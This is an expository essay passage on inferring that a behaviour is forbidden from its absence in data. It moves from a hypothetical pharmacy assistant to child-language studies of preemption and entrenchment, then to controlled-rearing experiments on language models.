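With even prior odds and the same number of absences, a likelihood ratio of 0.028 gives a 0.03 probability that the behaviour is permitted, and a ratio of 0.379 gives 0.27.

The middle row's 0.234 is the product of sixteen weekly probabilities. The first empty week has a probability of 0.8. Each empty week makes it a little more likely that the branch is well supplied, so the probability of another rises to 0.84 for the second week and about 0.96 for the sixteenth. In this model the chance of n empty weeks eventually shrinks in proportion to n^−0.8, so the evidence, measured on the log scale, grows with the logarithm of n. To match the evidence from one week at each of sixteen branches, the company would have to watch a single branch for about 266 weeks, or five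 years.

The bottom row allows for the branches having something in common. They may all share a chain's excellent warehouse, for example, so a visit to a new branch is not fully independent evidence. With one week at each of C branches, the chance of finding nothing is 4/(4 + C) under Zhao's assumptions, which is 0.2 for 16 branches and 0.01 for 396. Staying longer at the same few branches helps even less, because the evidence then grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of weeks. A floor can appear at the level of the branch or the chain. Visiting more branches removes it if only some branches never run out, but not if the whole chain may never run out.

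Absences in real speech do cluster this way. Zhao counted the articles *a*, *an* and *the* in recordings of eleven families, separately for each noun, its number and its grammatical role. In the adults' speech, 195 of 805 such groups contained no article. Randomly reshuffling the articles among the families, with the totals unchanged, gave 170 on average. For the children, the figures were 295 of 854 groups against 273. English permits these articles, so each absence is a permitted form missing from somebody's records, and these absences occur more often than chance alone would explain.

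The excess is modest, and the model built to explain it fits the adults' speech better than the children's. Of random samples of sixteen nouns from the adults' speech, 9.1% contained no article, and the model predicted 10.2%. For the children's speech, the figure was 5.4% and the model predicted 14.1%, a worse prediction than that of a simpler model that ignored differences between families. The preprint is therefore good support for the claim that absences cluster, but weaker support for any formula that turns a long run of them into a number. The counts also measure only the product of opportunity and choice, so we cannot tell from them whether a family had fewer reasons to use an article or preferred to omit it.

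A company would also have to find out which row of the table describes its own branches. In Zhao's simulations, data on 36 separate items identified the middle row correctly only 49% of the time, and it took 450 items to reach 97%.

### How did the records get into the file?

So far q has been the rate at which opportunities arise in the pharmacy, but the calculation needs the rate in the file. Suppose A runs out for 1% of prescriptions, and somebody at the company removed 99% of the shortage records as irregular before training the assistant. The opportunity rate in the remaining file is about 0.0001. If the company knows about the removal, 10,000 remaining records without a substitution leave the probability that substitution is permitted at about 0.42. If it doesn't know and uses the pharmacy's real rate, it will be practically certain that substitution is forbidden, even though it may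 be permitted.

Philosophers have studied the general form of this mistake. People often reject a claim because they think they would have heard about it if it were true. Sanford Goldberg discusses this reasoning in his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). It is good reasoning only if the person's sources have what he calls epistemic coverage. Pedersen and Kallestrup's *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013) lists five conditions from his work: there must be a source, it must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed for a report to arrive, the source must have been silent, and the person must be receptive, so that they would have noticed a report.

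The dispensing file could meet all five conditions for claiming that the pharmacist once gave B in place of A. But if A never ran out, the file fails the second condition for claiming that the rules *allow* the substitution.

For Pedersen and Kallestrup, a source has good coverage of a subject when, for a high proportion of claims on that subject, it gives the person evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. They derive from this that lacking good enough evidence for a claim can itself be good enough evidence against it. The derivation seems sound for a source of that kind, but "a high proportion" is a weak assurance for the company. Most common drugs run out at some point, so the file might contain evidence for nearly every substitution the rules allow and still contain none for this one. The missing substitutions would be those that pharmacists seldom need.

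Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, defends reasoning from ignorance when one would have known if things were otherwise, and adds that someone who knows this independently is in a position to gain knowledge. In the pharmacy case, the company needs independent knowledge that it would have seen a substitution, because the file determines only the product qr. Even with an estimate of r from comparable drugs, it would still need q.

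The company could ask the pharmacist whether A ever ran out. According to Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, Goldberg's coverage is a limiting case of Douglas Walton's view that people are entitled to close a question by arguing it through, a case in which hardly any exchange takes place. A company that trains an assistant on a file and never speaks to anyone at the pharmacy is in that position.

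### What learners assume about sampling

When Hsu and Griffiths taught adults an invented language, the speaker condition encouraged the learners to assume *strong sampling*, in which the examples come from the thing being learned. The guessing condition encouraged them to assume *weak sampling*, in which someone chose the examples in a way unrelated to the thing being learned.

Expert data fit neither assumption fully. The pharmacist chooses what to dispense from what the rules allow, which is strong sampling. But doctors write the prescriptions and a wholesaler decides when A arrives, so the situations in the file have no systematic connection with the rules. The company can therefore treat the pharmacist's responses to recorded shortages as evidence of what is allowed, but has no such justification for treating the range of situations that way. This distinction is harder to see in speech,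 because speakers choose their words and, to a large extent, their subjects.

That first experiment had only 22 participants, and most of the verbs in its language took a single word order, which might have made people reluctant to accept a second one. Hsu and Griffiths therefore ran another with 50 adults, added a verb that took two orders, and told participants beforehand that some verbs might do so. A third, with 80 adults, tested rules about contracting words instead of word order. In both new experiments, people who believed a speaker had produced the sentences were again more likely to reject the missing form.

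They also rejected forms that they had heard. In the first experiment, one verb appeared nine times in each of two word orders, always correctly. Participants in the guessing condition accepted both orders every time, while those in the speaker condition accepted them only 68% and 72% of the time. Hsu and Griffiths had not predicted this. When questioned afterwards, many participants in the speaker condition said they had not expected a verb to take two orders. Some may therefore have rejected the missing form because they expected each verb to have one order, rather than because they noticed that the form was absent.

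Participants in the speaker condition also heard ungrammatical sentences from a child, which may have made them stricter in general. When the experimenters removed these sentences, the difference between the conditions remained but was only marginally significant. They also tested only adults, and they call their conclusions about human language learning tentative until someone shows the same sensitivity in children.

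The first two experiments also asked people to describe scenes in the new language. Most participants in the guessing condition had judged the missing combination grammatical, but in the first experiment they used it in only 20% of their sentences with that verb. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two conditions in how often people produced it. People used each verb roughly as they had heard it used, whatever they believed about the rule. The third experiment instead asked people to choose between two forms on the screen, and the guessing group chose the missing form more often. If the company tests its assistant by counting how often it gives B in ordinary use, a low count similarly won't show whether the assistant treats the substitution as forbidden. To find out, the company would have to test the assistant in a shortage with B on the shelf.

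## How can a learner tell that the behaviour was to be expected?

The company still has to find out whether a chance to substitute arose, and how likely a pharmacist who was free to take it would have been to do so. Child language researchers have argued for about thirty years over which sentences give a child this kind of information.

### Two ways of counting

English speakers don't say *she laughed him* to mean she caused him to laugh, although *she rolled the ball* is fine. There are two main accounts of how a child could learn this from hearing only good sentences. According to *preemption*, the child counts the times a speaker expressed the same meaning in another form, such as *she made him laugh*. According to *entrenchment*, the child counts every sentence with the verb in it, including *he laughed* and *stop laughing*, and grows more reluctant to use the verb in new ways as the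 total rises.

| What the learner observes | Preemption counts it | Entrenchment counts it | Was it an opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *She made him laugh* | Yes | Yes | Yes, for *she laughed him* |
| *He laughed* | No | Yes | Seldom |
| A has run out, B is on the shelf, and the pharmacist phones the doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes, for giving B |
| The pharmacist dispenses A from a full shelf | No | Yes | No |

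A speaker who says *she made him laugh* wants to convey that one person caused another's laughter. *She laughed him* would have conveyed this in fewer words, so the speaker's choice not to use it is some evidence that it isn't allowed. A speaker who says *he laughed* is usually reporting a laugh without saying who caused it. *She laughed him* would not have served that purpose, so its absence on that occasion doesn't change the odds that it is allowed.

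Preemption does not supply the use rate r, though. *She made the ball roll* competes with *she rolled the ball* in the same way, and English allows both. Hearing the longer form tells the child that the speaker had an occasion to use the shorter one, but the child still needs to know how often speakers use the shorter form on such occasions when it is allowed.

The case for entrenchment is strongest when the learner can't see the opportunities. Some of the people who said *he laughed* would have mentioned who made him laugh if English had a short way to say it. A child who can't tell which occasions these were can still use the total as a rough guide, just as a company without a stock log can multiply its number of records by an assumed opportunity rate. Suppose that one use of *laugh* in 200 is a hidden opportunity of this kind and that r is 0.3. The expected number of opportunities in a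 thousand uses is then five, and the chance of never hearing *she laughed him*, if it were permitted, is 0.22. Ten sentences like *she made him laugh* would on their own put that chance at 0.03. Frequent use of a verb can therefore be real evidence, but each use adds little, and the strength of the evidence depends on a guess at the share of hidden opportunities.

People reject novel uses of common verbs more firmly than novel uses of rare ones, which many researchers took as support for entrenchment. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, found that this effect depends on whether speakers already have another way to say the same thing. People dislike *the magician disappeared the rabbit* more than *the magician vanished the rabbit*. *Disappear* is the more common verb, and both sentences compete with the *made the rabbit disappear* pattern. But people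 find it as acceptable to say that a lifeguard *swam* children to shore as to say that she *backstroked* them there, although *swim* is much more common. English has no single ready alternative for either.

### Freddie the frog's language

In an invented language, experimenters can keep constant how often people hear a verb and change only what the sentences mean. The research poster *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, by Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, describes such an experiment with 80 English-speaking adults. Each sentence was a verb followed by one of two particles, *gos* or *kem*. In 192 training trials, participants heard *chila gos* 64 times, *tombat kem* 64 times, and a third verb, *coomo*, 32 times with each particle. They never heard *chila kem*.

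In the preemption condition, both particles described somebody acting on an object, roughly as in *he dropped the ball* and *he made the ball drop*. Freddie could therefore have said *chila kem* instead of *chila gos* all 64 times. In the entrenchment condition, *gos* had the same meaning, but *kem* described the object moving by itself, as in *the ball dropped*. No scene paired with *chila* showed an object moving by itself, so Freddie never had a reason to say *chila kem*.

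Participants then rated sentences from Freddie's friend Ellie, who sometimes said silly things. The important comparison was between *chila kem* and *panjol kem*, where *panjol* was a verb that had not appeared in training. Since participants had heard neither combination, a general dislike of unfamiliar combinations should lower both ratings. But they had heard *chila* in training, never with *kem*, which could give them a further reason to rate *chila kem* low.

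Participants in the preemption condition rated *chila kem* lower than *panjol kem*, but those in the entrenchment condition did not. The poster reports a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, for each condition. It was 138.92 for preemption, which is very strong evidence of an effect, and 0.09 for entrenchment, which favours no effect by about 11 to 1. The poster paraphrases the inference as "I would have heard it by now", which is close to the title of Sanford Goldberg's chapter on the same kind of reasoning.

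*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara and colleagues, 2023) reports five such experiments with adults and children. Verb patterns are hard to teach to children, so the children learned nouns based on animal noises, such as *squeako*, with endings that showed number. In all five experiments, the preemption group rated unheard combinations lower for words they had been trained on than for new words, as the researchers had predicted. The entrenchment group showed no such effect in any experiment. Three experiments gave evidence that the effect was absent, and the other two were inconclusive.

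Zhao reanalysed the archived data from all 440 participants. For each person, Zhao subtracted the rating of unheard combinations of trained words from the rating of combinations with new words. This difference averaged 0.852 points more on the five-point scale in the preemption groups than in the entrenchment groups, with a 95% interval from 0.632 to 1.073. The gap between groups ranged from 0.650 to 1.041 across the five experiments. The archive for the first experiment has 82 participants but the published report has 80, so Zhao tried all 3,321 ways of leaving two out, and the gap for that experiment stayed between 0.892 and 1.176. The reanalysis estimates the size of the effect but does not replicate it, because it uses the same people as the original.

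Doubling the exposure seems to have made little difference. Participants in the third experiment heard each restricted verb 128 times, and the effect was 0.970 points, between the 1.041 and 0.797 found with 64 exposures. The calculation predicts this, because with r at 0.3 even twenty missed opportunities would reduce the odds of permission to less than a thousandth of their starting value. But the amount of exposure varied only between experiments, so one can't separate its effect from those of other differences between them.

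People's ratings were also somewhat related to what they said. When Zhao added a person's ratings of the unheard combinations to a model of that person's choices between the particles, the model assigned about 4% more probability to the choices the person had made. This gain is small, and the first experiment showed none, but judgement and use still matched better than in Hsu and Griffiths's first two experiments.

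In these experiments, the scenes showed everyone in the entrenchment condition that no opportunity for *chila kem* had arisen, so a learner following the formula should have drawn no conclusion from 64 uses of *chila gos*. The results are strong evidence that people don't count uses of a word when they can see that no opportunity arose. They don't test entrenchment's best case, where people can't see whether there were opportunities and might fall back on the word's total frequency. People often can't see this in ordinary conversation, and neither can the company without a stock log.

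Perek and Goldberg (2017) also found that learners take into account what a recorded form was used for. Adults learning two new constructions were willing to use a verb in a construction they had not heard it in if that construction expressed their meaning better. They were much less willing to do so when they had heard the verb used in only one construction for both meanings, and they were then more cautious with other verbs too.

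### Why studies of real speech disagree

Ben Ambridge, one of the researchers behind Freddie's language, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion with colleagues. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, they asked 72 people in each of three age groups (5–6, 9–10 and 18–22) to rate errors such as *Daddy giggled the baby* on a five-point scale, and compared the ratings with how often each verb occurs in English. Preemption predicts that errors will sound worse for verbs that are common in the nearest paraphrase, here *Daddy made the baby giggle*. They found no support for this. The adults and the 9–10-year-olds did rate errors as worse for verbs that are common overall, as entrenchment predicts.

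A verb that is common in one pattern tends to be common in others, and the overall count also includes the paraphrases. The two predictors therefore rise and fall together, which statisticians call collinearity. *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations*, which covers sixty verbs in each of five languages, cites correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 between the two predictors, depending on the language. The researchers had planned to test preemption and entrenchment separately, but they dropped those tests because they no longer considered them meaningful.

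In an ordinary regression with two predictors whose correlation is c, collinearity multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − c²). This factor is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.75 and 12.8 for one of 0.96. With a correlation of 0.96, researchers would need more than 750 verbs to estimate the two effects as precisely as they could with sixty verbs if the measures were uncorrelated.

The two predictors are so closely correlated that a regression can attribute the effect of both to whichever is measured better. Suppose children learn only from paraphrases, and a corpus contains 400 uses of *giggle*, of which three are paraphrases like *made the baby giggle*. Another corpus of the same size might have had one such paraphrase or six. The count of three is therefore a poor measure of how many paraphrases children hear, and the total of 400 may predict that number better. A regression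 could then show an effect of entrenchment among people who learn only by preemption. This may not be what happened in 2015, but the result alone cannot rule it out.

Later work by the same researchers does less to favour either entrenchment or preemption over the other. According to *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a 2018 synthesis by Ambridge and colleagues found that both effects are reliable but rarely separable. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* reports a combined effect of the two in English, Japanese, Hindi and Hebrew at all ages tested, but collinearity prevented the researchers from distinguishing them. In K'iche', a Mayan language with a small corpus, the only effect found was preemption, and it appeared only occasionally.

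The evidence is slightly clearer for words with *un-*. According to *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, preemption predicted how bad 9–10-year-olds found the ungrammatical forms, and entrenchment did not. An entrenchment effect appeared only among forms that people occasionally use, such as *unbandage* and *undelete*. Younger children showed neither effect, perhaps because both need a lot of experience.

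The experiments with invented languages deserve more weight on what a learner can infer from an absence, because they are designed to separate how often people hear a verb from how often they hear its paraphrases. The corpus studies are better evidence that people are wary of new uses of verbs they have heard often. They can't establish that hearing a verb more often causes the wariness, because people have also heard the most paraphrases for the verbs they hear most. A company that found its assistant more reluctant to substitute for its most common drugs would face the same difficulty, because those drugs also have the most recorded shortages.

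### Estimating the use rate from related behaviours

Since the missed opportunities can't supply r, the company can look at what pharmacists do when other drugs run out and the rules clearly allow a substitute. If they nearly always hand over the substitute, their failure to give B is surprising. If they nearly always phone the doctor anyway, it is what one would expect with or without a rule. (Algorithms that infer constraints usually take this expectation from the expert's reward.)

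Zhao's worked example for speech fits the pharmacy if every occasion is a counted shortage. The company begins with a probability of 0.80 that the rules allow B for A. It expects a use rate of about 0.20 but is quite unsure. It first looks at twelve shortages of other drugs, one at each of twelve branches, in which the pharmacist was free to substitute. It then looks at sixteen shortages of A with B on the shelf, four at each of four branches, in which the pharmacist never gave B.

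| Substitutions in the twelve related shortages | Expected use rate for A | Chance of sixteen misses if B is permitted | Probability that B is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.570 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.090 | 0.265 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The starting belief about the use rate counts as one substitution in five shortages. The company adds the twelve related shortages to these, so three substitutions among the twelve give a rate of four in seventeen, or 0.24. It then multiplies the starting odds of permission, 4 to 1, by the chance of sixteen misses. With three related substitutions, the result is 4 × 0.090 = 0.36, a probability of 0.265. Every row has the same sixteen misses and the same initial probability of permission, so the results differ only because of the shortages that did not involve A or B.

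The company should not treat the expected rate as certain, because twelve shortages are too few to rule out a much lower rate, and the four branches that supplied the misses may be unusually cautious. If it assumed a known rate of 4/17 at every branch, the probability of permission would fall to 0.05 instead of 0.265.

Related records can help even if nobody logged the shortages of A. In another version of the example, the company knows that a pharmacist who is free to substitute does so in 60% of shortages, but does not know how often shortages occur. It makes twelve checks on comparable drugs to estimate how often they ran out. If none of the checks shows a shortage, sixteen ordinary records without the substitution lower the probability that substitution is permitted only from 0.80 to 0.728. If three do, the probability falls to 0.418, and if six do, to 0.136. The company can use these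 checks in place of the missing stock log, provided that A runs out about as often as the drugs it checked.

That condition is the weak point of the method. Pharmacists may freely swap one hay-fever tablet for another and still phone the doctor about every blood thinner, even where the rules let them decide. A company that estimated r from hay-fever tablets would then wrongly conclude that many blood-thinner swaps were forbidden. Speakers' habits with one word are also hard to predict from their habits with others. Zhao tried to predict how often a noun takes *a* or *the* from the behaviour of other words that occur in similar surroundings. For adults' speech, the predictions were no more accurate than using the overall average, and for children's they were slightly less accurate. In Zhao's artificial grammars, similar surroundings had been enough to tell which unseen combinations were permitted,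 but they did not predict how often people use a permitted form.

The company also has to know from a source other than the file, such as the regulator's list, that the related substitutions are permitted. If it counted a substitution as permitted only when it appeared in the file, it would leave out every permitted substitution that pharmacists never make. Its estimate of r would then be too high, and it would give too much weight to the absence of B.

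Nobody has yet tested this kind of calibration directly in people. Zhao proposes an experiment in which learners would encounter the same number of omissions after different amounts of experience with related expressions. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiments in which people gave more weight to an absence when they had more reason to expect the event.

### When the likelier behaviour falls behind

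Reasons to think a behaviour is permitted are often also reasons to expect it. A substitute with the same active ingredient as drug A is very probably allowed, and a pharmacist would probably use it. If the pharmacist's data never show it, that is strong evidence that it is forbidden, and the learner can end up judging it less likely to be allowed than a substitute that seemed doubtful from the start.

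In Zhao's example with fixed rates, the company thinks that substituting B for A is permitted with probability 0.90, and that a pharmacist who was free to do so would make the substitution in 30% of shortages. For substituting D for C, the figures are 0.60 and 4%. The odds of permission therefore start at 9 for B and 1.5 for D. Each shortage in which the pharmacist could have made the substitution but didn't multiplies those odds by 0.70 for B and 0.96 for D.

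| Missed opportunities for each pair | Probability that B for A is permitted | Probability that D for C is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The odds for B start at six times the odds for D, and each missed opportunity multiplies that ratio by 0.70/0.96, or about 0.73. The ratio reaches 1 after ln 6 / ln(0.96/0.70) ≈ 5.67 missed opportunities, so the odds for D first exceed the odds for B at the sixth.

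The probability that D is permitted has also fallen, but more slowly, because pharmacists would seldom have given D anyway. When the probabilities for B and D cross, both are close to one half, so an assistant that picked the higher one would be choosing a drug about as likely to be forbidden as permitted. By the sixteenth miss, the company has good evidence of a rule against B but still knows very little about D.

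The reversal comes later if the company is unsure of the use rates. In Zhao's version with uncertain rates and four branches, B is still ahead by 0.006 after two misses at each branch, but behind by 0.166 after four. The reversal requires that experts would use the better-supported behaviour more often, so it would never come if pharmacists used both substitutes equally often.

This changes the case of an assistant that has learned from shortages of other drugs. Suppose the file shows twenty such shortages, and the pharmacist handed over a permitted substitute every time. The company reasonably concludes that B is permitted as a substitute for A with probability, say, 0.90. But the same twenty records also suggest that a pharmacist who was free to give B would almost certainly do so. If the company initially treated every use rate as equally likely, it should now expect such a pharmacist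 to fail to give B only once in 22 shortages. If the pharmacist phones the doctor once when A has run out and B is on the shelf, the probability that B is permitted falls from 0.90 to 0.29. A second call lowers it to 0.03. If A never ran out, the probability stays at 0.90.

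## Do language models treat absence from their training text as evidence?

Studies of real speech could not separate a verb's total frequency from the frequency of its paraphrases, because nobody can choose everything a child hears. A language model is a program that learns from text how probable each next word is. Researchers can choose all of that text, edit it, and train the model again from scratch.

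They call this method *controlled rearing*. They make two copies of a text that differ only in which sentences are missing, train the same kind of model on each, and compare the results. They also repeat the training from several random starting points, called seeds, which makes them less likely to be misled by chance differences. In the pharmacy example, the company would train one assistant on a file that includes the phone calls to the doctor and another on a file without them, and see which was more likely to give B.

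### Removing the rival form

Wang and colleagues used controlled rearing to separate preemption from entrenchment. They trained models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The models had 115 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and were built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The study covered six verbs: *go*, *laugh*, *cry*, *sleep*, *sneeze* and *smile*. In the training text, *laugh* appeared 1,781 times, including 99 in the pattern of *Mom made the baby laugh*, the rival form to *Mom laughed the baby*. The other verbs appeared in that pattern between 15 times (*smile*) and 1,295 times (*go*).

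For each verb, Wang and colleagues made one text without any of the rival uses and another without an equal number of other uses, such as *I laughed*. The verb was equally frequent in both texts, so entrenchment predicts no difference between the models. Preemption predicts that *Mom laughed the baby* will be more probable for the model trained without the rival uses. They trained five models with different random seeds on each text and scored 100 new sentences per verb by their average surprisal. A word's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so less expected words score higher.

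They first checked that models trained on the full text had learned the restriction. These models gave higher surprisal to sentences like *Tommy laughed Mary* than to *Tommy made Mary laugh*. The pattern was reversed for verbs that take an object, such as *hit* and *push*.

Removing the rival uses of a single verb generally made the unattested form *less* probable, the opposite of what preemption predicts. (One sentence in the preprint's results reports an increase instead, but the rest of the paper contradicts it.) If every rival use had been a missed opportunity, then at a use rate of 0.3 the 15 rival uses of *smile* would have cut the odds that the form was permitted to about half a percent of their starting value, but the models show no sign of such a calculation.

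The result is firmer for some verbs than for others. Wang and colleagues had reduced all words to their dictionary forms, so that the models would treat *laughed* and *laughing* as the same verb. When they skipped this step, the results for *sneeze* and *smile*, the two verbs with the fewest rival uses, switched to the direction that preemption predicts. They call the two sets of results largely consistent, but a change of sign for two of the six verbs is a reason for caution.

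They then removed all 7,452 uses of the rival form, for every verb at once, and compared this with removing the same number of other uses. Sentences like *Mom laughed the baby* now became somewhat more probable, as preemption predicts, although the effect was generally weak.

### Why might the rival form help?

Many English verbs allow both patterns, as in *she boiled the water* and *she got the water to boil*. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from such verbs that the two patterns go together, so each *made the baby laugh* counts as positive evidence for *laughed the baby*. A learner has to notice that two forms are similar before it can treat them as competitors, and these models may have noticed only the similarity. When every rival use is removed from the training text, a model can't learn the link between the patterns, so the rival form no longer supports *laughed the baby*.

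This explains why the wrong-way effect would vanish, but not why a small effect in the predicted direction would replace it. In another run, Wang and colleagues removed rival uses only for 174 intransitive verbs, 4,675 uses in all, and kept sentences like *she got the water to boil*. The models could still learn the link, yet for most of the six verbs the effect was close to that of removing every rival use. *Laugh* was the clear exception, with an effect in the wrong direction. The rival uses of many intransitive verbs may therefore together be evidence against *laughed the baby*, even though those of *laugh* alone are not. Researchers have treated preemption in people as specific to each verb, and Wang and colleagues propose an artificial-language experiment to test whether people also combine evidence across verbs.

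Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by looking at individual steps of training. Training processes the text in batches, here of about 8,000 words, and adjusts the model's parameters after each. They found the batches containing a rival use of one of their verbs and scored the test sentences before and after each of these batches. If the rival form preempts the other, *made the baby laugh* should become more probable after such a batch and *laughed the baby* less probable. Instead, the two scores mostly moved in the same direction.

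The correlation fits their explanation but supports it less strongly than it seems to. Each batch also contains thousands of other words, and the paired test sentences share a verb and two names, so anything the model learned about those words would shift both scores together. Batches without a rival use would be a useful baseline.

### The case for preemption in larger models

Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 14 existing models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared pairs of sentences such as *she donated the paintings to the museum* and *she donated the museum the paintings*, for 120 combinations of verb and construction. For each pair, they subtracted the surprisal of the usual sentence from that of the unusual one, in bits per word.

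For Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, the difference averaged 2.41 bits for verbs that strongly favour one form, like *donate*, and 0.33 bits for verbs that allow both about equally, like *give*. Across 80 verbs, the differences correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences. In a family of models of different sizes, this correlation rose smoothly with size, from 0.52 to 0.78.

They also compared twenty verbs that have one dominant alternative with twenty equally frequent verbs that have none. The average difference was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 for the second. Entrenchment alone would not predict this, because the two groups were equally common. (The paper credits the design to a study of attention and judgements of duration, apparently by mistake. It closely resembles Robenalt and Goldberg's comparison of *disappear* and *swim*.)

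Guo and colleagues base their causal claim on a separate experiment with the smallest GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 5,000 sentences per condition, using five random seeds.

| What the extra sentences contained | Change in the difference, in bits per word |
|---|---|
| Three times as much of the usual form | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally often | −0.43 |
| Three times as much of the unusual form | −0.29 |
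| Balanced sentences for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

The first three rows concern the same ten verbs. Guo and colleagues argue that a model that only followed frequencies would have changed as much in the third row as in the first. They conclude from the larger change in the first row that an established form suppresses its rival. They accept that the model's original text may instead have already favoured the usual form, so that the extra sentences reinforced an existing preference in one case and had to overcome it in the other.

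A more basic limitation is that the experiment did not test complete absence. In the second and third rows, the model read the unusual form itself. Even in the first row, the ten verbs had only a moderate preference for one form, so ordinary text contains the other form too. The experiment shows that the balance between two forms affects a model's preferences, but the pharmacist's record contains no substitutions at all.

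Both papers also acknowledge that fine-tuning begins too late to show how a model first acquired a restriction. Guo and colleagues describe training from scratch on edited text as the stronger test.

### Which score shows that a form is excluded?

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Wang and colleagues use the surprisal of the unattested sentence alone, while Guo and colleagues subtract the surprisal of its rival from it. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model, as these invented scores show.

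| | Few rival sentences in training | Many rival sentences in training |
|---|---|---|
| *Mom laughed the baby* | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| *Mom made the baby laugh* | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 3.0 | 4.0 |

More training on the rival has made both sentences more probable, so by the first measure the rival has helped the unattested form. But the rival's own probability has risen more, which has widened the difference between the two, so by the second measure the rival has preempted the unattested form.

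Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their own models. When they switched to the difference between the two forms' scores, *go*, *laugh* and *sneeze* seemed to show preemption, although the unattested sentences had become more probable in the models that saw the rival form. They conclude that the difference is misleading. Training on a form makes that form more probable, so a measure that includes its score will change even if the model learns nothing about the other form. The same objection applies to the comparison of forty verbs, because a dominant alternative is likely to have low surprisal just from being common. It also limits what the correlation with people shows, since most of the human data came from forced choices between the two forms, which also measure relative preference.

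However, the surprisal of the unattested form alone also has a weakness. The probability of *Mom laughed the baby* is again the product qr, where q is how often people want to say that a mother made a baby laugh and r is how often they would put it that way. If the researchers delete every *made the baby laugh*, they also delete most of the text's mentions of people causing laughter. The model may then give the unattested sentence a lower probability because its meaning has become rarer, which lowers q but is not evidence about whether the form is allowed. This could produce Wang and colleagues' result for single verbs even if the model has learned no link between the two patterns.

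Subtracting the rival's score removes this problem if the two sentences mean the same. Each sentence's probability is then q, the probability of the shared meaning, multiplied by the chance of choosing that form to express it. Subtracting the logarithms cancels q and leaves the model's preference between the two forms for that meaning. This is closer to what matters for preemption, although even a strong preference is not a prohibition.

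A fairer test would first describe an event, such as a mother tickling a baby until it laughs, and then score both ways of reporting it. It would also include, for comparison, a verb that allows both forms but usually appears in one. The choice of measure matters less for a pharmacy assistant tested in a shortage, because q no longer affects the result and becoming more likely to phone the doctor means becoming less likely to do something else.

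### A new verb that never appears in the passive

English speakers reject *one hour was lasted by the meeting* but accept *the editor was defenestrated by the writer*, though few have ever heard either sentence. Leong and Linzen (2024) open *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* with this pair.

Researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 100 million words of web text, about as much language as a person meets by adolescence. For each verb, they calculated the *passive drop*, which is how much worse a sentence scores in the passive than in the active. Across 28 verbs, the models' passive drops correlated at about 0.9 with those of English speakers.

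They then edited the training text so that *drop*, which passivises easily, had the same ratio of active to passive uses as *last*. They kept 3,253 of its 3,279 active uses and 18 of its 1,146 passive uses. They did this for twelve pairs of verbs, and the passive drop of the edited verb increased by two to four points each time. But in eleven of the twelve pairs, the edited verb still passivised more easily than the verb whose ratio it matched. The models must therefore have used something besides the ratio, perhaps the verb's meaning or its similarity to other verbs.

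Their last experiment comes closest to the pharmacist's case. They added up to 2,000 active sentences with an invented verb to the training text, and no passive ones. The more of these sentences a model read, the larger the verb's passive drop became. A learner that treats each active sentence as a missed chance to use the passive would show the same pattern. About one English utterance in ten is passive. If a permitted passive is used at that rate, 44 missed chances would reduce the odds that the verb permits it to about 1% of their starting value.

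The passive drop is a difference between two scores, so the dispute about measures applies here too. Leong and Linzen report that sentences containing the new verb scored higher as the verb became more frequent. After about 1,000 uses, they scored the same as those sentences did with their original verbs. If this holds for the passive sentences alone, then each active sentence made the passive more probable, and the drop grew only because the active gained faster.

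An active sentence uses the verb and is also the usual alternative to the passive, so the experiment can't show whether the models were responding to how often the verb appeared overall or to how often it appeared in the active.

Leong and Linzen also tested whether a verb's meaning affects how easily it passivises. Verbs whose object undergoes a change, such as *murder*, tend to passivise more easily than verbs like *border*. *Cost* and *resemble* became easier to passivise when they were put into sentences taken from verbs like *drop*, but *last* did not change consistently. The invented verb showed a slightly larger passive drop when its objects underwent a change, which is the opposite of what they had predicted, but they count this as support for an effect of meaning.

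### Two groups of verbs with the same gap

Language models sometimes respond differently to two verbs that are missing from the same pattern in their training text. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, trained small models, with 8.4 million parameters, on about four million words of speech to children. The text contained 26 verbs that appeared in only one of the two patterns *give a book to her* and *give her a book*. Linguists classify 12 of these verbs as also allowing the other pattern and 14 as not allowing it. For example, *deliver* and *say* both occurred only with *to*, but English allows *she delivered them the box* and not *they said me hello*.

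On average, the models favoured the missing pattern more for the verbs that allow it than for those that don't. None of the verbs had appeared in that pattern in the training text, so the models must have used other clues, such as the kinds of words that appeared with each verb. Misra and Kim chose their final model design partly because it showed this difference most strongly, so their results probably overstate its size.

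They also taught the models an invented verb, *pilk*, from a single sentence in one pattern and measured how probable it became in the other. They varied features of that sentence, such as whether each noun phrase was short or long, a pronoun or a full noun, already mentioned or new. The models extended the verb to the other pattern more readily when the sentence put short and familiar things first, as English speakers prefer. For instance, *Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants* should encourage the other pattern more than *Jenny pilked a box with blocks to her*.

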